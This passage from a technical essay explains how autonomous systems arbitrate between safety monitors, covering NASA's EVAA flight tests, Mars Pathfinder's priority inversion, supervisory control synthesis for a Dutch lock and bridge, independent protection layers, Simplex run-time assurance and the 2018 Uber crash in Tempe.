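5. Once the light aircraft is out of danger, the air monitor withdraws its request. The ground monitor now has the highest consequence and takes over, if there is still room to turn. If there isn't, the drone crashes, and the pilot of the other aircraft survives.
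6. If the drone clears the hillside, the ground monitor withdraws as well and the drone returns to its route.

If the drone carried a passenger, both consequences would be loss of life, and the rules would need a finer scale, perhaps one based on the number of lives at risk.

They might also need to include likelihood. A small chance of hitting another aircraft may be less bad than the certain loss of the drone, but the words "loss of life" and "loss of property" don't show that. Leaving out likelihood matters little if each monitor waits until the last moment to request a manoeuvre, because harm is then nearly certain without one, but it matters more if monitors act early. Ancel (2024) describes other NASA flight tests with software that assesses risks, such as loss of control, during flight.

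Giving all control to one monitor can also mean missing a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers. If a steep climb would do so, the air monitor should choose it over the right turn, but it needs information about the hillside to make that choice. A diagram of EVAA's second phase in Skoog's slides includes a signal labelled "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that the designers meant to give the winning monitor information about which manoeuvres would create another danger. That would in effect add the robot arm's principle to the ranking, so that the most urgent task comes first and the less urgent one influences the choice among the remaining options.

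### Why several simple monitors need an arbiter

NASA used separate monitors for different dangers, although a single monitor could have avoided conflicts between them. Hook and Skoog argue against such a "mother of all" monitor because several simple systems are more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. Skoog told Aviation Week that a monitor containing the logic for every hazard would be as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was meant to keep safe. He compares the separate monitors to how pilots check the ground and then the traffic around them, because nobody can weigh everything at once in a time-critical emergency.

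In an earlier presentation, *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog makes it a core principle that each module has a single safety function. This also makes EVAA easy to extend. By 2021 the team was using the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and closed airspace, and Skoog estimated that he could add weather avoidance in the simulator in less than four weeks. But one programming error in the shared code could disable several monitors at once (a common-cause failure).

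Because the monitors are separate, none of them accounts for the dangers that the others cover. An ordinary safety switch has two positions, one for the mission software and one for the safety function. With several monitors, the switch needs more positions, and something has to choose among them. Hook and Skoog derive the rest of the design from this need to choose, reasoning that a choice among monitors requires a consequence for each one and that consequences require rules of behaviour.

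A common scale keeps the arbiter small. With eight monitors, a designer who wrote a separate rule for each pair would need 28 rules, and more to handle three dangers at once. With a common scale, each monitor needs only its own rating, and a new monitor adds one rating to compare without changing the others. But a rating that is too high lets a minor monitor take control from all the others.

Separation puts the predictions about terrain and traffic into modules that engineers can test one at a time, but leaves the difficult part of the problem, the comparison between a hillside and an aircraft, to the rules. It still helps with certification, because a short list of ratings is much easier to review than one large program with the same comparisons scattered through its code.

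### What NASA tested

Flight tests with several monitors began in May 2017 on a small drone. Skoog's slides list, as one accomplishment, a flight in which EVAA passed control between conflicting monitors. The drone faced a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, and waypoint following, the geofence monitor and ground collision avoidance each controlled it at different points. One aim was to see how the monitors would interact when only the arbiter connected them. The flight is evidence that such handovers can work on a real aircraft, but it can't establish how often they fail.

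The larger project that followed, Resilient Autonomy, brought in the US Department of Defense and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA planned four software builds:

- a read-only version that received sensor data;
- a version that flew avoidance manoeuvres when a person threw a switch;
- a version that avoided the ground and other aircraft by itself;
- a final version with many more monitors, including forced landing and geofencing.

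The team planned to fly them on the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically, but the Covid-19 pandemic closed the flight programme and the engineers moved to simulators in their homes. They connected the real EVAA hardware to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, which supplied the signals that sensors would normally produce. A pilot flew with a joystick, and EVAA took over when it detected a danger.

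NASA reports that in simulation the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then being considered for small unmanned aircraft. Its forced landing system did at least as well as human pilots working by line of sight in rural and wilderness areas. Each of these results concerns a single safety function. The main claim about the arbiter comes from the project's own report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), whose abstract states that EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards and could handle highly complex situations better than people can. That is a strong claim to base on simulation, where engineers choose the hazards and the sensors behave as modeled.

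NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing* reports the end of the project, which closed without completing its flight tests. NASA's technology transfer office took over the software, while the Department of Defense, the FAA and bush pilots in Alaska looked into uses for it.

EVAA flew again, under the name "middleware", on two Sikorsky helicopters between 2022 and 2023. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.7 flight hours over 23 missions. In one test a helicopter descended towards Long Island Sound until ground collision avoidance intervened, and in another it flew towards a virtual wall 3,000 feet high. But only one algorithm was active at a time, so the arbiter never had to choose between algorithms. The paper lists running all the safety monitors together as possible future research.

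Skoog has since continued the work at his own company, in partnership with the defence firm Shield AI. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes a flight in November 2025 in which a light aircraft turned left and climbed to avoid both terrain and traffic on its right. Logan is an engineering director at Shield AI, so this is the company's own account. The case is also easier than the valley, because one manoeuvre avoided both dangers and neither monitor had to be overruled.

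### Rapid switching and starvation

A coordinator can rank tasks in the right order and still produce bad behaviour over time. One common failure is rapid switching between tasks, which engineers call chattering. Suppose two monitors rate their consequences at 50 and 49, and sensor noise moves each rating by up to 2. The order can then reverse with every new measurement. If one monitor calls for a left turn and the other for a right turn, the aircraft may keep switching between them without completing either.

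Designers usually prevent rapid switching between subsystems with hysteresis, which lets a subsystem take control only if its rating exceeds the current one's by a margin, say 5. They can also set a minimum time before control can switch again. Either measure delays the response to a real change, so the margin should be only slightly larger than the noise in the ratings.

Broad categories such as life and property protect EVAA against reversals caused by small changes in a rating. Chattering, or repeated switching of control, can still occur at the safety boundary. For example, a monitor steers the drone away from a hillside and returns control to the mission software, which resumes the same route towards the hillside. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of the draft second edition of an industry standard for such safety switches from the standards body ASTM, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn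 that designers must prevent frequent switching when control returns to the complex software. EVAA's design includes a function that replans the route in flight, which would remove the cause. Skoog's diagram also shows checks on whether a monitor persists and whether the mission makes progress.

Starvation is the opposite problem, in which lower-ranked subsystems never get control. Suppose task 1 requires a robot arm's hand to follow an exact position and orientation, which takes six numbers to specify. If the arm has six joints, task 1 usually leaves no freedom to move in other ways. N₁ is then zero, and a second task, such as keeping the elbow away from a wall, can't influence the arm's motion while task 1 lasts. Similarly, a low-priority program on a shared processor never runs if higher-priority programs always have work to do.

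Operating systems often deal with starvation by "aging", which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. Another solution is to reserve a minimum share for every task. Ranking by consequence can avoid starvation without these measures if the ratings are updated as conditions change. A low battery threatens only the mission at first, but later it threatens the drone itself, so its rating should rise. If the designer gives it a fixed rating, the drone may keep dodging minor hazards until it runs out of power.

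### Priority inversion on Mars

In a priority inversion, a high-priority task waits for a low-priority one while medium-priority tasks keep the low-priority task from finishing. The best-known case occurred on NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997. The lander's computer began resetting itself within days of starting to collect weather data.

A single processor ran all the lander's software. Its operating system, VxWorks, always ran the highest-priority task that was ready to run. The weather task had low priority. A distribution task, which passed incoming data to the rest of the software, had high priority. A bus scheduler, which organised traffic on the lander's data connection eight times a second, had higher priority still. The weather and distribution tasks shared a data channel, and a lock let only one of them use it at a time.

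1. The weather task took the lock.
2. Before it could release the lock, tasks of medium priority became ready and interrupted it.
3. The distribution task woke up and took the processor from them. It needed the lock, so it had to stop and wait for the weather task.
4. The medium tasks resumed. Since they outranked the weather task, it couldn't run, and the lock stayed closed. In effect they now outranked the distribution task as well.
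5. The bus scheduler woke for the next cycle and found that the distribution task had not finished. It treated this as a serious fault and reset the computer.

The lander kept the data it had already collected, but each reset cancelled the rest of the day's planned activities. Engineers had seen such resets before the landing but had been unable to reproduce them. This time they ran a duplicate of the system on Earth with detailed logging until the failure recurred, and the log showed the sequence of events that led to it.

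The fix was priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock that a more important task needs temporarily runs at that task's priority. The weather task would then outrank the medium tasks until it released the lock. Suppose, for illustration, that the weather task needs the lock for another 5 milliseconds and the medium tasks have 200 milliseconds of work. Without inheritance, the distribution task waits 205 milliseconds, which is longer than the scheduler's 125-millisecond cycle. With inheritance, it waits 5 milliseconds. VxWorks already offered this option, but it was off for this lock. The engineers tested the change on Earth and sent up a patch that switched it on, and the resets stopped.

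Pathfinder followed the ranking in every decision about the processor, but the fault was in the lock, which the ranking did not cover. Other coordinators can have the same gap. EVAA's monitors, for example, share a map manager and a trajectory manager. If an unimportant monitor could hold up the map while the ground monitor needed it, the ground monitor's request would not reach the Moral Compass in time, however sensibly the Moral Compass ranked consequences.

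### Who sets the ranking

In all four schemes, people decide what matters most before the machine runs. Skoog stresses that EVAA leaves the rules for weighing consequences to a regulator or whoever else has authority over the flight. The rules can differ by location. Graham Warwick, who interviewed Skoog for Aviation Week, gives the example of a delivery drone that crosses open country in Oklahoma and adopts local rules on noise and privacy when it reaches Tulsa.

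Writing the judgement down in advance lets others inspect it. A regulator can read that life comes before property, ask what happens when two lives are at stake, and demand a change before the first flight. Since the same inputs always produce the same choice, testers can also check in a simulator that the software follows the rules. Operators need to understand its choices during flight, and *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture’s (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022) describes work on tools that show them what EVAA is about to do.

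The rules cover only situations that their writers thought of and the monitors can detect. If hundreds of people are holding a festival in a field that the drone's map shows as empty, the ground monitor will still rate a crash there as loss of property. The Moral Compass may then steer the drone towards the crowd to avoid a less serious accident elsewhere, even though it is following a rule that puts people first. A human pilot might see the crowd and turn away.

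Industry standards mostly let the designer decide how a coordinator chooses which subsystem comes first. The draft standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe requires a clear logic for choosing between monitors but does not prescribe one. They ask researchers to study the problem in more detail.

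## The case that a supervisor can be proved correct

A regulator can read NASA's rules for weighing consequences, but reading a rule doesn't show what it will lead to after a long series of events. Some engineers go further and argue that if one explicit component makes all the high-level decisions, a computer can check every situation that component could face and prove that none of them breaks the rules. The mathematics comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the 1980s.

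### What a supervisor can forbid

The theory describes a system as a set of states and the events, such as a machine starting or a message arriving, that move it from one state to another. Its basic form includes the order of events but not the time between them. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can forbid, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. The start of a machine is usually controllable, while a breakdown or a lost message is not.

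After each event, the supervisor determines which controllable events to forbid next. It cannot make anything happen, so an operator or a local controller still chooses among the remaining events. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Supervisory controllers*, a supervisor typically sits above the controllers that deal directly with sensors and motors, and can also coordinate lower-level supervisors.

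The designer supplies one model of what the system can do and another of what it may do, and software computes a supervisor from the two. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists four properties that the result is certain to have:

- Safety: the system meets every requirement in the model.
- Controllability: the supervisor forbids only controllable events.
- Nonblocking: the system can always still reach a "marked" state, which the designer has chosen to represent a finished task.
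- Maximal permissiveness: the supervisor forbids no more than it has to.

Ramadge and Wonham proved that if the supervisor can observe every event, there is a single least restrictive solution, so the designer never has to choose between rival ones. (In bad cases that solution allows nothing at all.)

### Two machines and a buffer

Suppose machine 1 makes parts and puts them into a buffer that holds one part, and machine 2 takes parts out. Each machine is idle or working and the buffer is empty or full, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combined states. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting, but once machine 1 has started, nothing can stop it from finishing and delivering its part. Machine 1 must never deliver to a full buffer, and machine 2 must never start when the buffer is empty.

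| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Empty | Idle | Forbids machine 2 to start |
| Working | Empty | Idle | Forbids machine 2 to start |
| Idle | Empty | Working | Forbids nothing |
| Working | Empty | Working | Forbids nothing |
| Idle | Full | Idle | Forbids machine 1 to start |
| Idle | Full | Working | Forbids machine 1 to start |
| Working | Full | Idle | Keeps the factory out of this state |
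| Working | Full | Working | Keeps the factory out of this state |

In the last two states, nothing has gone wrong yet, but machine 1 may finish at any moment and its part would have nowhere to go. The supervisor has to act one step earlier, by forbidding machine 1 to start whenever the buffer is full. This leaves six states. A rule that only prohibited delivery to a full buffer would be useless, because the supervisor cannot enforce it.

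A stricter supervisor could let machine 1 start only when the buffer is empty and machine 2 is idle. That would also be safe, but the machines could never work at the same time. If every job takes ten minutes, the factory would finish a part every twenty minutes instead of every ten. A supervisor that never let either machine start would also be safe, and it would be nonblocking if the idle factory is the marked state, so only the requirement of maximal permissiveness rules it out.

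Adding a reasonable rule can cause deadlock. Suppose a manager wants machine 2 to process parts in pairs, so it can start only when two parts are waiting. Machine 1 makes one part, which fills the buffer. It can't start another until machine 2 takes the first, and machine 2 can't start until there is a second. Production stops, even though the pairing rule would work with a larger buffer and the buffer rule works without pairing.

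### How software computes a supervisor

The basic algorithm works backwards from the bad states.

1. Combine the models of the components into one model that contains every combination of their states.
2. Remove the states that break a requirement.
3. Remove any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
4. Remove any state from which the system can no longer reach a marked state.
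5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The supervisor then forbids every controllable event that would lead out of the remaining states. In the factory, step 2 removes the overflow (which a full model would include as an extra state), and step 3 removes the two states in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full. With the pairing rule, step 4 also removes everything that follows the first start of machine 1, so the only possible supervisor keeps the factory idle. An engineer can therefore learn before the factory is built that the rules conflict.

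For large systems, the software describes sets of states by conditions instead of listing each state. The condition "machine 1 is working and the buffer is full" describes two states in the small factory. If the factory had 40 more components with two states each, the same condition would describe about 2.2 trillion states. Binary decision diagrams store such yes-or-no conditions compactly, and synthesis programs can carry out all five steps on the diagrams.

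### The Algera lock and bridge

Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling for supervisor synthesis*, computed a supervisor for the Algera complex near Rotterdam, which has a lock for ships and a road bridge that opens above it. The supervisor has to control 80 actuators, using 96 sensors and responding to 63 commands from a human operator. The engineers built the model from 16 templates, which they reused for 239 small components, and took the requirements from the design documents of Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency.

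| System | Combined states | Requirements | States under supervision | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 306 | 1.1 × 10²² | 2 seconds |
| Bridge | 1.9 × 10²³ | 155 | 4.2 × 10¹² | 114 seconds |
| Both | 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 491 | 4.5 × 10³⁴ | 2,080 seconds |

A computer can do the calculation for a real installation in about 35 minutes. The number of states is a poor guide to how long the calculation takes, since the bridge has far fewer states than the lock but took much longer. The calculation for both combined took about 18 times as long as the two separate calculations added together, although Rijkswaterstaat's documents contain only four rules that link the lock to the bridge, such as the rule that the bridge may move only when the gates are still.

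The software had to add very little to the requirements. One requirement is that a gate's paddle (a cover over a hole that lets water through the gate) must be open whenever the gate is not closed. To guarantee this, the software added conditions for opening gates and closing paddles. The existing requirements were enough for all other events. Much of the software's value was therefore in confirming that 491 requirements can be met at the same time without blocking the system, which nobody could have checked by hand.

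Reijnen and colleagues then ran Rijkswaterstaat's acceptance tests on a simulation, and one test failed. The gates on the sea side could start to close while the lights for ships leaving on that side still showed green. The supervisor met all its requirements, but the original documents lacked the one that would have prevented this. The engineers wrote the missing requirement, which Rijkswaterstaat has since added to its own list. They found the gap only because a test happened to cover it, and they did not run the tests for broken components.

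A supervisor of this kind also can't guarantee that something will happen. It can prevent a gate from starting to move after someone presses the emergency stop, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a moving gate will halt. Reijnen and colleagues suggest checking such properties separately or using an extended form of synthesis.

Rijkswaterstaat still decided, after several pilots, to use the method for renovations of locks and movable bridges, according to TNO-ESI's *Successful collaboration with RWS*. IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* reported the decision in March 2025. The agency will use the method to work out the control requirements before it invites tenders, and outside companies will continue to write the control software. That seems sensible, because the weak point at Algera was the list of requirements. The method can also produce the final software.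 On one Rijkswaterstaat bridge, code from a synthesised supervisor passed the regular site acceptance test.

### State counts multiply

Ten components with four states each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combined states, and twenty have about 1.1 trillion. This growth is called state explosion. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm is efficient relative to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of components.

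Binary decision diagrams often help, but no method can be fast in every case unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. Suppose engineers have several nonblocking modules and want to know whether the combination is nonblocking too. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) notes that a closely related check, whether the modules conflict, is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) shows that the nonblocking check remains NP-complete, and so probably still has no fast general method, even if the modules share only one event.

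These hardness results concern the worst case. Masopust cites work in which ordinary computers checked several practical systems with 100 million states, and the Algera model was far larger. A lock designer can reasonably ignore the worst case once the program has produced an answer. The hardness results matter more to someone who wants a guarantee that the program will also finish for the next, larger system.

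### Smaller supervisors and simpler models

Engineers mainly deal with state explosion through modular synthesis, in which they compute a small supervisor for each requirement and run all the supervisors together. An event can then happen only if every supervisor allows it.

Ramadge and Wonham give an example with three machines that can break down. Two of them feed a buffer and the third takes parts from it. The rules forbid overfilling the buffer or trying to take a part from it when it is empty, and they set the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. Four small supervisors have exactly the same effect. The one that prevents overflow only has to keep track of the number of empty places minus the number of feeding machines at work. (It subtracts the working machines for the reason that machine 1 could not start in the small factory: each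 of them may deliver a part that nobody can refuse.)

An engineer can understand and change a supervisor that small, but still has to check that the supervisors do not conflict with each other the way the buffer and pairing rules did. In general, this check is the same PSPACE-complete problem as before. Designers can sometimes avoid most of the work. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) identifies cases in which a control problem splits into smaller ones or needs no synthesis, although in the worst case the problem cannot be reduced.

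The other reply is abstraction, which replaces each component with a simpler model that contains only what affects the others. If each of the ten four-state components can be modelled with two states, the combined model shrinks from 1,048,576 states to 1,024. The proof then holds only if the simpler models leave out nothing that could cause a violation or a deadlock.

Some designs add a coordinator that observes only the events the modules need to agree on. But *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* warns that this coordinator is likely to grow in some cases as the number of components increases, because more events have to pass through it. Finding the smallest suitable set of events is NP-hard, and sometimes no workable supervisor exists for that set. In response, the paper proposes arranging coordinators on several levels. All of these methods work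 best when the subsystems interact little, a property Simon called near-decomposability.

### When no one sees every event

The guarantees so far assume that the supervisor observes every event. If it can't observe some events, it may have to be more cautious. Ramadge and Wonham describe two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the vehicles must never be in the same section. One crossing between sections goes undetected, and not every crossing has a stoplight. The supervisor therefore holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the fourth section. With partial observation, there may also be no single least restrictive solution, and several design problems become much harder to solve computationally.

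Another difficulty arises when several observers each see a different part of the system. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give an example that can be applied to a buffer. Deliveries and removals should alternate, and the only possible fault is one or more extra removals at the end. One observer sees only deliveries and has counted three, while the other sees only removals and has counted four. Each count is normal by itself, so neither observer can detect the fault, but anyone who receives both counts can see that there was one removal too many.

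This is a good argument for a coordinator, since a central point can recognise violations that no local observer can. But we can't always tell in advance whether a central point would be enough. It is enough if, for every good sequence of events and every bad one, at least one observer can tell the two apart, a condition called joint observability. Earlier research proved that this condition is undecidable, which means that no program, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every system whether the condition holds. Researchers then used this result to show that some problems of decentralised supervisory control are also undecidable.

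Tripakis and Rudie propose a stricter condition that a program can always check. It requires that, for every sequence of events, at least one observer can tell on its own whether the sequence was good or bad. Systems that meet this condition don't need a central point to make the judgement, but the buffer with its two counts does not meet it.

### Robots that keep their decisions in one program

The question of whether a supervisor can be proved correct also arises for autonomous robots, which work in less orderly settings than factories. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that engineers put the high-level decisions once made by a pilot or operator into a separate program, called an agent, which must be able to explain why it chose one option over another. Engineers can then verify the agent by model checking, in which a computer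 checks every possible execution of a program against a formal requirement. Unlike supervisor synthesis, which constructs a component that meets the requirements, model checking searches for cases in which an existing agent fails them.

Fisher and colleagues argue, based on the architecture they present and earlier work on verifying such agents, that engineers can prove an agent will always make the correct decision, and even a safe and ethical one. This is true only if "correct" means correct given what the agent believes about its surroundings. For example, a model checker can go through every combination of beliefs a drone's agent might hold and confirm that it never chooses to land where it believes there are people. If the camera misses the people, the drone may still land on them even though the proof is valid. NASA's ranking rules have the same weakness when a crowd gathers in a field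 that the map shows as empty.

Still, the separation is useful. After an accident, investigators could find out whether the agent chose badly or received bad information. Engineers could also replace the camera software without proving the decision rules again, as long as the agent still received the same kinds of information.

Fisher and colleagues write that no finite model can accurately describe the outside world, so a model checker can't explore all of it. A simplified model will probably be wrong somewhere, and they also recommend systematic testing and monitoring during operation. In 2018 they considered the verification of practical autonomous systems to be at a very early stage.

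### When the plant differs from the model

Every proof described here needs either an explicit model of states and events or a program whose decisions a computer can check one by one, and a learned orchestrator has neither. Even a good model can differ from how the plant behaves. If the buffer's sensor sticks at "empty" in the two-machine factory, the supervisor will let machine 1 start when the buffer is full. The proof is still valid, but its model has no state for a broken sensor. An engineer can add states for this fault and any others they think of, but each added fault multiplies the number of states in the model.

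Simulations of a Black Hawk helicopter show that a simplified model can greatly underestimate risk. In *Integrated decision and control of human-engineered complex systems* (2006), Tolani, Ray and Horn designed a discrete-event supervisor that switches between flight controllers, some quick but risky and others slow but stable. They estimated the risks from a simplified linear model with 10,000 random variations. The two riskiest controllers had estimated chances of instability of 46% and 42%, but in a more detailed simulation both became unstable every time. A supervisor that treated these two as usable in an emergency could have passed every check against the simplified model and still have lost control of the helicopter.

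Fisher and colleagues propose that the robot check the model's assumptions while it runs. The agent has a "self model", which describes how each part should behave, and a "safety model", which records the limits within which the regulator approved the robot. If a sensor that should send 20 updates a second sends only 10, the agent can conclude that it is faulty, ignore it and notify the operator. A sensor that has lost its calibration but still sends 20 wrong readings a second is harder to catch, because the agent can recognise the fault only if its self model also describes plausible readings.

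## The case that the safety check must be independent of the coordinator

If a robot's agent checks its own sensors, a fault in the agent can also disable the check. Safety engineers in chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aviation usually have the coordinator and local controllers handle performance, and use a separate, simpler protection layer to prevent disasters. The relays that disconnect customers on a power grid play a similar role. On this view, the coordinator can be complicated or even poorly understood, because nobody relies on it for safety.

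### What the rules require

A chemical plant, for example, may have a tank that must not overflow. The plant's control system reads a level sensor and adjusts the inlet valve. The protection layer has its own sensor, valve and simple logic unit, and it shuts off the inflow when the liquid reaches a fixed height. IEC 61511, the main safety standard for the process industries, calls the first system the "basic process control system" and the second a "safety instrumented system".

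The standard's first edition, IEC (2003), already had one clause on using the control system as a protection layer and another on failures that several layers might share. Engineers who apply the standard take each accident scenario, estimate how often the initial fault occurs, and multiply by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. They may count the control system as a layer, but Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that they can credit it with reducing the risk by no more than a factor of 10, however good its record. They may count it at most twice in a scenario, either as the cause and one safeguard or as two safeguards. A second control computer on hot standby can take over if the first breaks down, but it doesn't count as redundancy because it normally runs the same program and so has the same programming errors.

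IEC 61511 allows some sharing between control and safety systems, but it requires a control system not built to the safety standard to be separate enough that its failure does not compromise the safety system. Suppliers now sell products that combine the two. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) offers guidance to buyers because such integration may affect what it calls the "fundamental requirement for separation".

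US nuclear rules are stricter. Under Criterion 24 of the General Design Criteria, if any single control component fails, or any single component that control and protection share, the remaining protection system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Criterion 22 also requires diversity, meaning different designs or operating principles, as far as is practical. For example, one channel might shut the reactor down on high pressure and another on high temperature.

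These rules are meant to guard against common-cause failure. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, its predecessor asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to search their designs systematically for such failures, and the criteria became final in 1971. How much diversity is enough remains unsettled. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that countries use different criteria for backup shutdown systems and have not reached a consensus. Regulators relax the principle where less is at stake. According to NRC guidance, most research reactors and similar facilities can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without separating reactor protection from other subsystems.

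### What independence is worth

Suppose a control system fails dangerously once every 10 years and its protection layer fails on 1 demand in 100. If the two fail independently, 1 in 100 control failures leads to an accident, so there is one accident every 1,000 years.

Now suppose that 10% of control failures also disable the protection, perhaps because both use the same power supply. The expected number of accidents per year is then

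0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109

or one accident in about 92 years. The table gives the expected years between accidents for other cases.

| Control failures that also disable protection | Protection otherwise fails 1 time in 100 | Protection otherwise fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 910 | 5,003 |
| 1% | 503 | 910 |
| 10% | 92 | 99 |

With a 10% overlap, making the protection layer ten times as reliable adds only seven years, and making it perfect would add eight. Reducing the overlap to 1% adds more than 400 years, so an engineer in this position should separate the power supplies before buying a better sensor.

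The overlap is the hardest of these numbers to measure. If the control system fails once in 10 years, no single plant will have enough failures to distinguish an overlap of 1% from one of 0.1%, so engineers estimate it from checklists and the pooled experience of many plants.

Using different teams doesn't guarantee independence. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

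### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

A chemical plant can often shut down when something goes wrong. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its protection layer needs a controller of its own. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, provides one. It is a form of run-time assurance, in which software checks commands while the system operates and replaces dangerous ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts:

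- The primary controller pursues performance. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it safe.
- The backup controller is usually simple and only has to keep the system out of danger.
- The monitor predicts whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary.
- The switch decides which controller's commands go through.

The pilot is the primary controller of an F-16, and the ground collision avoidance system is a backup that can only roll the wings level and pull up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

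Engineers can replace the primary controller without reverifying the rest of the system, because the monitor uses only the aircraft's state and the command. This is a large advantage when the primary controller learns or changes often.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the primary controller, and that safety depends on the backup and the switch running correctly. If all three run on one computer and it freezes, the backup and the switch stop too.

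### Where to put the switching boundary

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limits, and recoverable if the backup can also keep the system within those limits from then on, so the car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

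A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 m/s and a braking rate of 8 m/s², that is 25 metres.

Switching at exactly 25 metres would be too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the primary controller may accelerate in between. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 25.8 metres to stop. So the backup has to take over if the wall is less than about 27.8 metres away.

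At each check, the monitor calculates where the primary controller's command would take the car by the next check, and allows the command only if the backup could still stop the car from there. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, from a state that passed the previous check. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one.

This holds only if the assumed braking deceleration is right. If a wet road halves it to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the backup takes over at 27.8 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 13 m/s. The designer can assume a wet road from the start, but then the car will brake much too early on dry roads.

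More complex machines rarely have such a simple formula for their recoverable states. Engineers can calculate a cautious boundary in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation, as the F-16 system does when it compares a predicted pull-up with a map of the terrain. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but it takes computing time, and small errors grow as the prediction gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still sorts the available methods by how they trade computing time against caution.

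The backup does not have to be proved safe if the monitor checks every plan it proposes. When a new plan fails the check, the system keeps following the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved this arrangement safe. In one of their case studies, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

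### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

The car was a Volvo XC90, which came with Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber had added a driving computer that automatically switched Volvo's system off when engaged. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which braking command took priority.

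- **5.6 seconds before impact:** Radar detected the woman, and the computer classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the computer predicted that she would stay still or continue along the next lane. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
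- **1.2 seconds:** The computer predicted a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the human operator.
- **0.2 seconds:** The danger remained. The hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

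Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the computer time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn.

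Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations were the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

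In the calculation above, 10% of control failures also disabled the protection. In Uber's cars, the figure was 100%, because Volvo's braking system was off whenever the computer drove.

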